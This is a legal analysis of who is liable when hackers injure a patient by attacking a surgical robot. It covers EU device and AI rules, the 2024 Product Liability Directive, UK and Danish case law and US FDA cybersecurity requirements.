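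For the example case, the most relevant part of the guidance is its list of security capabilities, which includes node authentication, by which machines confirm each other's identity, and transmission integrity, which protects messages against alteration in transit. The command channel lacks both. The list is only indicative, so omitting a capability is not automatically a breach, but the manufacturer would have to explain what it did instead. It could not easily justify relying on the hospital's firewall, because the group expects a device to have several layers of defence and not to depend on the security of its surroundings.

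The group also expects hospitals to segment their networks, install security updates as the manufacturer instructs, and report suspected security events to the manufacturer without delay. It calls this joint responsibility but acknowledges that the MDR does not make these expectations legal duties for hospitals. In variant B, a hospital that did not install the May update would have failed to follow the guidance but would not necessarily have breached the MDR.

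### Does the regulation leave too much to guidance?

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think the MDR itself should connect safety and security. They consider a document without legal force inadequate for this, and suspect that some manufacturers would rather let accidents happen and deal with the lawsuits afterwards.

They are right about the document's status. The guidance carries a notice that its views are not binding and that the Court of Justice has the final say on what Union law means. It is therefore surprising that they also believe the guidance "dispels any doubt" that a patient can rely on the MDR to sue over an attack, since a non-binding document can support that argument but cannot settle it.

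The criticism is weaker on the content of the MDR. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja write that the regulation does not literally mention security, although a few pages earlier they discuss the words "information security" in section 17.2. Their review of Annex I also leaves out section 18.8, the clearest rule against intrusion. The basic duty to protect a device is therefore already binding. The guidance adds detail, such as which protections to consider and how to document the choice. It makes sense to keep such detail out of legislation because attacks change faster than the European Union can amend a regulation. But a manufacturer and an authority may then disagree about how much protection was enough, with no binding text to settle the question.

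Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's doubts about enforcement are more persuasive. National authorities have strong legal powers to demand documents and free samples, inspect without notice, carry out laboratory tests and order a manufacturer to correct or recall its robot. But in practice, as the two observe, the authorities depend heavily on what manufacturers give them, and it is unclear whether an evaluation includes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device. The two also object that Article 101 of the MDR, on the designation of authorities, does not require security staff. That is correct, though the article does oblige member states in general terms to give their authorities the resources and knowledge they need, without specifying a number of specialists.

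The notified bodies, which examine the robot before sale, get little attention in this criticism. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) summarises an evaluation of the system, which by then had 51 notified bodies for the MDR. The Commission found that slow and fragmented designation of these bodies had limited capacity and led to uneven oversight, which contributed to differences in how they assess devices. It also found that the MDR had made devices safer. None of these findings measures how well anyone checks security, and Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja concede that little is known about what regulators do in practice. These problems make a shortage of security expertise likely, but nobody has demonstrated one.

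### Robots that use artificial intelligence

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which the MDR does not. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their life. They must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change their behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns to make errors.

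Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, who had only the 2021 draft of the Act, welcomed it because it explicitly addressed attacks and required regulators to have suitable staff. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. This would include the learned surgical controllers that Jin and colleagues attacked, if a company sold them. The Act does not cover a robot that only carries out the surgeon's movements, without any AI, and the robot in the example case appears to be one of these.

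The words "where appropriate" in Article 15 will be difficult to apply. Training on attacked images, one of the defences that Jin and colleagues tried, made their controller much less successful when there was no attack. Article 15 can hardly require a defence that makes the robot worse at surgery. It might instead mean that a controller with no workable defence should not be used in the operating theatre, or should be used only where an attacker cannot reach its video feed.

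Article 15 does not yet apply to such devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

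### The Cyber Resilience Act and the revision of the MDR

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected hardware and software, but Article 2 excludes devices that fall under the MDR because the MDR has its own security rules. Citeline's *Medical Devices Excluded From EU Cyber Resilience Act Proposals* reported that the Commission confirmed the exclusion when it proposed the law.

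In Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's light bulb scenario, the exclusion oddly spares the robot's maker a reporting duty that applies to the bulb's maker. The Act covers products like the internet-connected bulb, and its preamble specifically mentions attackers who pass through several products to reach a target. The Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The bulb's maker must now give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product. There is no equivalent duty under the MDR, which ties its deadlines to incidents. The Act's design requirements follow in December 2027.

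The Commission's proposal to revise the MDR, published on 16 December 2025, would narrow this gap and answer part of the complaint about guidance, although its main purpose is to reduce costs and paperwork. According to *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, an overview by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the proposal would write cybersecurity explicitly into the general safety requirements. It would also require manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to national computer security response teams and to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

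Other parts of the proposal would loosen the rules. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* notes that the deadline for reporting serious incidents would rise from 15 to 30 days. According to the same article, a manufacturer could also agree a plan for changes to a device with its notified body in advance, then make those changes without fresh approval. This could help the manufacturer release security updates sooner if the plan covered them. The proposal would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of regulated products. Article 15 would then no longer apply to them directly, but the Commission would have to take Article 15's requirements into account when making further rules under the MDR.

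None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text. The Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent checks, but the warning about AI is reasonable regardless. The member states agreed their position in the Council on 8 December, according to the TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*.

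### The American rules

In the United States, the FDA itself reviews most higher-risk devices before sale. Congress gave it specific authority over device security in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the connection requirement broadly, so a network socket or a USB port can be enough. A surgical robot that receives commands over a hospital network would almost certainly qualify.

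A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device must submit a plan for monitoring and addressing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for coordinating disclosure with the people who find them. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. It must provide updates on a regular, justified schedule for known vulnerabilities that pose an unacceptable risk, and as soon as possible, outside that schedule, for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

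The manufacturer also has to supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components in the device. When somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used component, the manufacturer can check the list to see whether its device contains that component. This would help with a problem like the Windows flaw in Intuitive's 2024 notice, but it would not reveal the weakness in the example case, where every component may be sound and the designers left out a check on the commands.

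The FDA's premarket guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, is more useful for finding that kind of omission. The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model, which sets out how someone might attack the device, along with diagrams of the device's connections and the results of security tests, including penetration tests. The guidance's security objectives include authenticity, which covers data integrity. A reviewer who followed it would probably ask how the robot verifies that a command came unaltered from the surgeon's console. Like the European guidance, it is not binding, but the FDA can refuse an application that lacks what section 524B requires. The 2025 edition added a chapter on that section.

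The American statute is more specific than the MDR about updates and documents, and it makes failing to maintain the required security processes or provide updates a prohibited act. But it covers only applications submitted since 29 March 2023, so a robot that the FDA cleared earlier is covered only if the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new application. Hospitals keep expensive equipment for years, so many of the devices in use will have gone through the older process.

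### The Illumina settlement

A manufacturer can also face a government claim over poor security even when nobody has been hurt. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that Illumina, an American maker of genetic sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle such a claim. The department relied on the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false payment claims to the federal government.

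The department alleged that Illumina sold federal agencies sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities between 2016 and 2023, lacked an adequate product security programme, and falsely represented that its software met cybersecurity standards. The case was settled without a finding of liability, so these remained allegations. A former Illumina manager, who had started the case as a whistleblower, received $1.9 million of the settlement.

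The department contended that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. The loss was financial, because the agencies had allegedly paid for security they did not get. That makes the case far easier to bring than a patient's claim, which requires an injury and an attack that caused it. For the same reason, the settlement is of limited use to a patient's lawyer. It is also not a court ruling, it concerns sequencers rather than devices that move inside the body, and the money goes to the government and the whistleblower.

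### Regulatory breach and the right to damages

The MDR protects patients mainly by controlling what manufacturers may sell. If the authorities found the open command channel in the example case, they could order the manufacturer to correct the robot or take it off the market, but they could not award the patient the €200,000. Article 10(16) requires manufacturers to have sufficient financial cover for their potential liability and leaves injured people's compensation claims to the applicable Union and national law.

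Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja see a breach of the manufacturer's duties under Article 10 as a clear way to show liability in national law. An expert could use section 18.8 and the guidance to explain what protection the robot should have had. In a claim based on fault, the manufacturer's inaction after April would be strong evidence of carelessness. Under the 2024 Directive, a breach of mandatory safety requirements can lead a court to presume that the product was defective. But the patient must still connect the breach to the torn artery.

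A CE marking does not prove that a robot was safe enough. A notified body may have missed a security weakness, or attackers may have discovered one years after the assessment. A court hearing a product liability claim has to decide for itself whether the robot was legally defective. In the United States, private individuals cannot sue to enforce the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so a patient has to bring a claim under state law, and federal device law may preempt that claim.

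## Is a robot that can be attacked defective under the older European law?

Under the 1985 Directive, the patient has to show that the robot lacked the safety people were entitled to expect when the manufacturer put it on the market. A successful attack does not by itself make the robot defective. The patient would probably succeed on this point if the manufacturer left out a protection that engineers already knew to be necessary, but the claim would probably fail if the protection was sound at the time and attackers only learned to defeat it years later.

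### Where the older law still applies

The 1985 Directive governs robots that reached the EU market before 9 December 2026, which for now means practically every surgical robot in an EU hospital. The right to claim ends ten years after the manufacturer put the individual robot into circulation, unless the patient has already gone to court. Robots sold in the last weeks of the old regime could therefore lead to new claims until late 2036. Within that period, the patient has three years to sue from the day they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity.

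The older law has no end date in the United Kingdom. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 Directive, and Parliament has not adopted the European Union's 2024 changes. Unless Parliament does so first, a British patient injured by a robot sold in 2028 will have to meet much the same test as a Danish patient injured by one sold in 2024.

### The test of defect

Under Article 6 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "a person is entitled to expect". The 1987 Act uses the phrase "persons generally", and the Directive's preamble refers to the public at large. The required level of safety is therefore the same whatever a particular patient believed about computer security, and a judge decides what it is.

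The judge must consider all the circumstances, and Article 6 names three of them. The first is the product's presentation, which includes advertising, instructions and warnings. The second is the use that the manufacturer could reasonably expect. If the manufacturer knows that hospitals connect its robot to a shared network, the robot has to be acceptably safe on such a network. The third is the time when the robot that injured the patient was put into circulation, not the first of its model, so a manufacturer that sells a ten-year-old design in 2024 has to meet the expectations of 2024. But a robot does not become defective merely because somebody later sells a better one.

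Marketing seems relevant to the patient's claim, though Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja disagree. A manufacturer that advertises a secure data link raises the level of safety the public may expect. An instruction to keep the robot on a separate network might lower that level, but a court could give little weight to a warning that only the hospital's engineers would read.

### The Danish argument that an attack reveals a defect

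Danish law lets the patient claim directly against the manufacturer, as the oxygen machine case U.1960.576H established. Denmark's product liability act applies the Directive's test. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja argue that a patient can expect an operation to fail only because of the operator's mistakes or a mechanical or safety failure, not because of an attacker. On this view, an injury caused by an attack shows the robot was less safe than the patient was entitled to expect.

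The argument has some appeal, because a patient under anaesthetic can do nothing about the robot's security. It also fits the law, under which the test is whether a product was safe enough and there is no separate rule for security. But it too readily treats what patients expect as what they are entitled to expect. Nobody expects a stranger to walk into the operating theatre and strike the robot's arm, yet the arm would not be defective if that happened. It is also odd to assume that patients should accept mechanical failure, because a mechanical failure caused by bad manufacture is the ordinary example of a defect.

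The same two writers reach a different result under an older Danish test, which they would use only for products outside the Directive, such as completely custom-made robots. The test is whether a product is "unreasonably dangerous". They accept that any networked device is dangerous to the patient but doubt that the danger is unreasonable, because such injuries seem uncommon. Frequency is a poor measure here, because a rare danger can be unreasonable if it could kill someone and the manufacturer could have removed it cheaply.

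### Immunity or reasonable resistance

English judges have disagreed about how much safety the public is entitled to expect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfused blood. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the public was entitled to expect blood free of infection, so the infected bags were defective even if the blood service could not have avoided supplying them. Applied to surgical robots, this reasoning could support a right to expect a machine that no attacker can turn against the patient, whatever the protection cost.

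The High Court's decision in *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016) supports the opposite answer. The stem of an artificial hip had broken about three years after surgeons implanted it. The manufacturer had sold nearly 133,000 of these stems and knew of 26 fractures. Mr Justice Hickinbottom decided that the product was not defective. He reasoned that no medical product is completely safe, so a court may weigh a product's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was practicable. According to Kennedys, the manufacturer's solicitors, the judge said the court's task was to assess "the appropriate level of safety" based on the information before it.

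Crown Office Chambers' *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016) presents the judgment as a departure from the blood case, and DAC Beachcroft's *The Consumer Protection Act revisited* calls it a radical reappraisal. It is unsurprising that both firms welcomed the judgment, since Crown Office Chambers had represented the defence in the hip case and DAC Beachcroft had done so in the blood case. But they are right that the two judges approached the test differently.

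Mr Justice Burton separated standard products, which are as the manufacturer intended, from non-standard ones, such as an infected bag of blood among clean ones. Mr Justice Hickinbottom rejected this division as "unnecessary and undesirable". It would be awkward to apply to an attacked robot. A robot with an open command channel leaves the factory identical to every other robot of its model, and differs from them only once an intruder has altered its commands, long after the manufacturer sold it. The infected blood was already harmful when the hospital received it. Even the blood case therefore gives limited support to a right to expect a robot that is completely immune to attack.

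Reasonable resistance is the better standard. It requires a robot to withstand the attacks its designers could be expected to provide for, given the harm at stake and the effect of each protection on surgery. Requiring authenticated commands is easy to justify, because encryption took little computing power on the RAVEN II. A robot without the motion detector that Alemzadeh and colleagues built would be harder to call defective, because the detector's frequent false alarms could interrupt operations.

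A claimant's lawyer might object that asking what protection was practicable brings negligence back into strict liability, since the court then seems to be judging the engineers. There is some truth in this, and the two inquiries will often use the same expert evidence. But if a careful team left the channel open because of an understandable mistake, the manufacturer might escape liability in negligence and would still be liable under the Directive, because the robot would be just as unsafe.

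### Comparison with other robots

The later case of *Gee v DePuy* (2018) concerned artificial hips in which metal moved against metal. According to Global Compliance News, the claimants argued first that the hips tended to shed metal debris, which caused a harmful reaction in some patients, and second that they had a materially higher risk of early failure than comparable products. The court found it "untenable" to treat the shedding of debris in normal use as a defect merely because some patients reacted badly. The second argument failed on the evidence.

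Any networked robot is open to attack to some degree, much as any metal hip sheds debris. A patient who proved only this would probably lose, and should instead compare the robot's design with those of others on the market, since there is no record of injuries from which to calculate rates of harm. The patient would have a good case if competing robots verified every command and this one did not. If all manufacturers left their command channels open, the comparison would favour the defendant, though a judge could still find that the public was entitled to expect more safety than any of them provided.

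The judgment in *Gee* also helps claimants. The judge assessed the required level of safety at the date of supply, but used later evidence to determine how safe the hips had been. A patient could therefore rely on a laboratory test from 2027 to show what an attacker could have done to a robot sold in 2024. Proof can still be hard to obtain. The Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU* also lists the UK Supreme Court's *Hastings* judgment among the leading decisions. In that case too, a patient with a metal hip lost because he had not proved that it was less safe than the alternatives.

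The manufacturer will also cite the CE marking. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, quotes Mr Justice Hickinbottom's view that the marking may be "powerful evidence" of adequate safety in an appropriate case, particularly where experts with full information have examined every aspect of the product. The marking would therefore be weak evidence in an attack case if the notified body had never tested the command channel. According to Legal 500, an English court may find a product safe enough even though it fails to meet a technical standard, and compliance with the regulations is not an automatic defence.

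### The tobacco case and "systemic damage"

Danish courts recognise an argument that could defeat the claim even if the robot is dangerous. In U.2015.572H, a smoker with cancer sued a tobacco manufacturer and lost because the harm was "systemic damage". The product was not defective because its danger was generally known and unavoidable for anyone who smoked. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja consider whether a robot's manufacturer could use the same argument.

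They doubt that the danger is sufficiently known. The tobacco case requires knowledge of the particular product's danger, so the manufacturer could not rely on a general awareness that hackers attack computers. They are less sure about avoidability. They suggest that an attacker's takeover of the robot's controls may be unavoidable because the manufacturer cannot perfectly control the network that carries the commands, but that the manufacturer can build suitable defences against the other failures.

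A manufacturer's lack of control over the network is a reason to authenticate the messages sent across it. Authentication is designed for such networks, and it would have stopped the takeover that Bonaci and colleagues demonstrated. The manufacturer has a better argument about attacks that block or delay messages, because authentication cannot prevent them. But the manufacturer can still choose how the robot behaves when messages stop arriving. An instrument that keeps moving when that happens may well be defective, even though no manufacturer could have guaranteed the connection.

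The comparison with tobacco is also weak because smokers expose themselves to a danger that comes from ordinary use, whereas a surgical patient cannot inspect the robot and an attack is not part of its ordinary use. The danger must also be unavoidable; if public knowledge were enough, every widely reported attack would improve the manufacturer's defence, which would be absurd. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja conclude that a manufacturer is unlikely to show that the danger was both publicly known and unavoidable, and that the judges might not apply the test even if it did. Their conclusion is convincing when the robot lacks a check on commands, although their account of avoidability is not.

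### The Boston Scientific judgment

In 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a device can be defective before anyone has shown that it is faulty (C-503/13 and C-504/13). Boston Scientific had found through its quality controls that a component in certain pacemakers could deteriorate and drain the battery early. According to the law firm Michelmores, the risk of failure was 17 to 20 times the normal level. In some of the company's implanted defibrillators, a magnetic switch could stick and prevent the device from treating a dangerous heart rhythm. Surgeons replaced several patients' devices, and German health insurers sued to recover their costs, although nobody established that the removed devices were faulty.

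The Court held that if a series of products has a potential defect, a national court may classify every product in the series as defective without proof that the individual device is faulty. It reasoned that because the patients are vulnerable, the safety they are entitled to expect is "particularly high", as quoted in A&L Goodbody's *European Court ruling extends liability of manufacturers for defective medical devices*. The devices lacked that safety because of their "abnormal potential for damage". The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells calls this reasoning very significant in *Don't skip a beat*.

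Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Hunton, an American law firm, regrets that the ruling's broad language seems to apply to all products. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) take it to be limited to life-sustaining devices with a raised risk of premature failure, but acknowledge that national courts might go further. A surgical robot is not an implant and does not normally keep the patient alive, but the Court's concern for vulnerable patients applies just as well to someone undergoing surgery with an instrument beside an artery.

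A patient injured in an attack would argue that a vulnerability shared by every robot of a model is an even clearer defect than the one in the pacemakers. Only some of the pacemakers would have failed early, so the Court had to allow a defect in the individual device to be inferred from the series. An open command channel is part of the design, so every robot of that model has it. The patient also need not wait for attacks on other robots, because under the judgment a potential for damage can be enough.

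The manufacturer would answer that the pacemakers could fail without anyone's interference, and at a rate engineers had measured. A vulnerability injures nobody until an attacker uses it, and there are no figures for how often that happens. Nearly all complex software has undiscovered weaknesses, so if each one were a potential defect in the Court's sense, almost every networked device in the hospital would be defective.

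One way to reconcile these arguments is to focus on the word "abnormal". Networked devices normally have some vulnerability, so having one is not in itself an abnormal potential for damage. But a surgical robot that obeys commands without checking where they came from is abnormal, at least if such a check was already practicable. The ruling therefore supports a claim based on a serious and specific weakness, but not one based only on the possibility of an attack. No court has yet applied the ruling to a weakness of this kind.

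The insurers had also claimed the cost of the replacement operations, and the German court asked whether this was damage under the Directive (EU Law Radar). The Court of Justice held that it was, if the replacement was necessary to restore the safety patients were entitled to expect. For the defibrillators, the German court had to decide whether deactivating the magnetic switch would be enough. Similarly, if a software update can fix a pacemaker's security weakness, a patient who has the pacemaker replaced instead may be unable to recover the cost.

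### Undiscovered flaws and new methods of attack

Even when the robot is defective, the manufacturer can use the development risk defence in Article 7(e). The manufacturer must prove that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the robot into circulation. Member states could exclude this defence from their national laws, but Denmark and the United Kingdom have it.

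The Court of Justice interpreted the defence in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), decided in 1997. The European Commission had objected to the 1987 Act's test, which depends on what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered. The Court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the Act more leniently than the Directive permits. But it interpreted the Directive strictly. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced accessible knowledge at the time, including knowledge from outside the manufacturer's industry. That would include a published university experiment but not an exploit that an intelligence service kept secret.

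Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja describe the standard as the knowledge of the entire industry, which is slightly too generous to manufacturers. They also argue that the defence does not normally cover zero-day attacks, which use a weakness before the manufacturer has had any time to fix it, because such attacks are always foreseeable. Their conclusion is mostly right, but their reason is not quite the legal one, because Article 7(e) concerns whether anyone could have discovered the defect. A manufacturer might foresee that attackers will find some weakness in its software and still be unable to find the particular weakness they use.

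Suppose the robot does authenticate its commands, but a programming mistake lets an intruder bypass the check. Nobody notices the mistake until the attack. It was in the robot on the day of sale, so the patient can argue that the robot was always defective. The defence would succeed only if the best testing methods accessible at that time could not have revealed the mistake. If an ordinary code review or penetration test could have revealed it, the defence would fail even though the manufacturer's own testers missed it. The defence will therefore rarely succeed for ordinary programming mistakes.

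The position is different if the robot was built correctly and someone later invents a new method of attack. The software has not changed since the sale, but its protection no longer works. The patient's claim is likely to fail before the court reaches any defence, because the public was not entitled to expect protection against a method that nobody had thought of. The patient could reply that the weakness was in the robot all along, but the manufacturer could then raise the development risk defence, which fits these facts well.

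Future attacks by quantum computers are a poor example of what a manufacturer could not defend against, although Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja use them as one. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a powerful enough quantum computer could break widely used encryption. A manufacturer that sold a robot with such encryption in 2024 could not say that the weakness was undiscoverable. It would have to argue that the public was not yet entitled to expect protection against a machine that did not exist, and the robot's expected working life would then matter.

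### Defects that arise after sale

The manufacturer also escapes liability under Article 7(b) if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when it put the robot into circulation. In an attack case, the defect is the weakness that let the intruder alter the robot's commands. That weakness was there from the beginning, so the manufacturer cannot rely on this defence merely by showing that the robot worked perfectly until the attack. Whether the intruder's crime should excuse the manufacturer is a separate issue.

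If a software update in 2026 introduces a weakness in a robot sold in 2024, the manufacturer has a plausible defence, even though it created the weakness. The patient could try to treat the update as a separate product with its own date of circulation. But the 1985 Directive defines products as movable things and electricity. It has never been clear whether that includes software supplied over a network, so a claim in negligence might be safer.

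The analysis differs if the manufacturer promised maintenance at the time of sale. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja regard software maintenance as part of a robot's expected use. If they are right, the public might be entitled to expect from the start that the robot would remain protected, and a manufacturer that stopped supplying updates would have sold something less safe than it appeared. The argument is attractive, but it fits somewhat awkwardly with a test based on the safety the public could expect when the robot was put into circulation.

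### The review of British law

The same problem appears in the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). Because courts assess a defect as at the time of supply, latent defects for which nobody can claim may arise in new technologies. The terms of reference also include the question of how well the "entitled expectations" test works for such technologies.

In its October 2026 consultation paper, the Law Commission provisionally proposes a clearer and more structured framework for deciding whether a product is defective. Software would count as a product however the supplier delivers it, which would remove the doubt about downloaded updates. The existing defences would remain, adapted for digital products, so manufacturers would probably keep some form of the development risk defence.

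The Commission would also restart the ten-year period when a producer substantially modifies a product, and extend it to 25 years for latent harm. Restarting the period could matter for a robot that receives a major software upgrade late in its life. The extension would rarely help the victim of an attack during surgery, because an injury such as a torn artery is apparent at once.

The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. The government has promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Commission's work. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the government has not said whether it intends to create a right to compensation, impose statutory duties on suppliers, or both.

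### Variant A: the robot sold in 2024

In variant A, the manufacturer sold the robot in 2024 with a command channel that accepted altered messages. Bonaci and colleagues had recommended authenticating every message nine years earlier, and European guidance had listed protection against altered transmissions since 2019. The manufacturer could reply that the researchers were concerned with public networks, while its robot used the hospital's own. But intruders had broken into hospital networks well before 2024, and a manufacturer that sends surgical commands over one should expect more break-ins. A Danish court would probably find the robot defective, and an English court applying *Wilkes* would probably agree unless the manufacturer showed that checking commands would have made surgery more dangerous.

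The defences would not help the manufacturer much. The channel was open on the day of sale, so the defect did not arise later. The development risk defence depends on what anyone could have discovered in 2024, when published research had already shown how to look for the weakness, so it does not matter that the manufacturer learned of it only in April 2027. The defence for defects caused by complying with mandatory rules would not apply either, because no rule required the manufacturer to leave the channel open.

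The patient would still have to prove that an attack happened and that it caused the injury. The patient would have enough time to bring the claim, since the three-year period cannot begin before the injury in June 2027 and the ten-year limit does not expire until 2034.

The manufacturer's failure to act between April and June adds little to the claim under the Directive, because the relevant date for that claim is in 2024, but it would help much more in a Danish claim based on fault. If the channel had been sound by the standards of 2024 and its weakness had emerged only in 2027, the fault claim might be the only one with a real chance of success.

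## What does the European Union's 2024 directive change?

Under the 2024 Directive, a manufacturer remains responsible for a robot's security for as long as it can supply software updates. If attackers learn to defeat the robot's protection years after the sale and the manufacturer sends no update, an injured patient may have a claim that would probably fail under the 1985 Directive. The new rules also recognise that a security weakness can make a product defective, though not every weakness does. They change less when the robot had an obvious weakness on the day of sale, because the 1985 Directive already gives an injured patient a good case.

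### When the new rules apply

The 2024 Directive originally applied to products that reached the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 Directive continued to apply only to products that reached it before that date. Neither would have covered a robot first supplied on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, closed this gap by changing the date to 8 December.

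As adopted, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also covers products put into service without first being placed on the market, and it counts as a manufacturer anyone who makes a product for their own use. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja concluded that the useful Danish claims do not extend to completely custom-made robots, because nobody has put them into circulation. Under the new wording, a hospital that builds a robot and operates on patients with it might be liable as its manufacturer. The use must be part of a commercial activity, but the preamble counts products made for a publicly funded service as commercial, so a public hospital would not necessarily be exempt.

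Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries, including Denmark and Germany, had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no progress that the firm knew of.

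Germany then moved quickly. Its parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month, with effect from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden and Austria were slower. The Swedish bill would apply only from 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*), and the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

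The Danish Ministry of Justice published a draft act for consultation on 9 January 2026 (CMS, *Transposition Time Updates*, 2026), and Reed Smith still listed it as a draft in the summer. The Danish lawyers Mikkelsen, Petri and Bak regard the new rules of evidence as its most far-reaching change (*Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026). Medicoindustrien, the Danish association of device makers, accepted the need for a modern law and noted that the draft covers much of its members' software (*Høringssvar vedr. høring over forslag til lov om produktansvar*, 2026).

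A patient can be worse off if a state is late in putting the Directive into national law, because until then an individual normally cannot enforce it against a private company. In the meantime, a court has to apply the old national act and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows. The court could probably take security into account when deciding what safety the public may expect, but it would find it much harder to disregard a defence that the old act expressly gives the manufacturer.

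The national laws that implement the Directive should be nearly identical, since Article 3 forbids member states to give more or less protection than the Directive does, except where the Directive allows it. CMS notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, unlike the rest of the United Kingdom.

### Software, services and components

Software is a product under Article 4, whether the hospital receives it inside the robot, downloads it or uses it on a remote server. This settles whether downloaded updates count as products, which was unclear under the older law. Software developers and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. If one company builds a robot and another writes defective control software for it, an injured patient can claim the whole loss from either.

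The robot's manufacturer is also liable for defects caused by open-source software that it builds into the product. The 2024 Directive exempts people who develop and share such software outside any business, so if a faulty encryption library made the robot defective, a patient could sue the manufacturer but not the volunteers who wrote the library.

Some digital services count as components too. A "related service" is one that the product needs to perform at least one of its functions, and it counts as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control. One example in the preamble is a service that monitors a person's health using a product's sensors. If a robot's manufacturer runs the online platform that carries a surgeon's commands to a distant hospital, the platform is probably a related service, because the robot cannot perform remote surgery without it, but a service that only collects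 logs probably does not qualify.

The manufacturer has control if it supplies or integrates the service itself, or authorises or consents to somebody else doing so. It does not consent merely by making a connection possible or recommending certain brands. If a hospital buys its own remote-link equipment, the robot's manufacturer is therefore not responsible for that equipment merely because it can connect to the robot.

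### The new test of defect

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than European Union or national law requires. The 1985 Directive contained only the first test. The second gives the patient another way to argue that the robot was defective, since the MDR requires protection against unauthorised access. An expert could try to show that the robot did not meet that requirement without first establishing what the public expects of surgical robots.

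It is uncertain how far a claimant can rely on this route. Article 7(2) lists product safety requirements again among the circumstances a court must consider, and under Article 10 a breach of mandatory safety requirements creates only a presumption of defect, which the manufacturer can rebut. These provisions would have little purpose if every breach automatically made a product defective. A sensible interpretation is that the requirement must concern the safety of the robot itself, so an incomplete technical file would not be enough. The MDR's security provisions are also loosely worded, so the parties will often argue about the same engineering evidence as under the older law.

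The circumstances in Article 7(2) also include the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with this one, including through a connection. Equipment on the hospital's network clearly qualifies. The light bulb that Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja imagine is less certain to qualify. A manufacturer whose software interprets camera pictures should foresee ordinary changes in lighting. Whether it should foresee an attacker adjusting the bulb to cause a particular mistake is less clear, although the experiments by Jin and colleagues make such an attack more plausible than it was in 2022.

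A court must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This would apply to a surgical controller that adjusts itself during hospital use. If the manufacturer trained the controller once and then left it unchanged, a patient injured through an adversarial example would have to base a claim on the controller's design and security instead.

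The patient has a stronger argument under the 2024 Directive's provisions on interconnection and cybersecurity than under "reasonably foreseeable use". The Medical Device Coordination Group treats the exploitation of a weakness as foreseeable misuse under the MDR, which appears to help the patient. However, the Directive's preamble connects foreseeable use with "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and an intruder's behaviour is not lawful, though it may be predictable.

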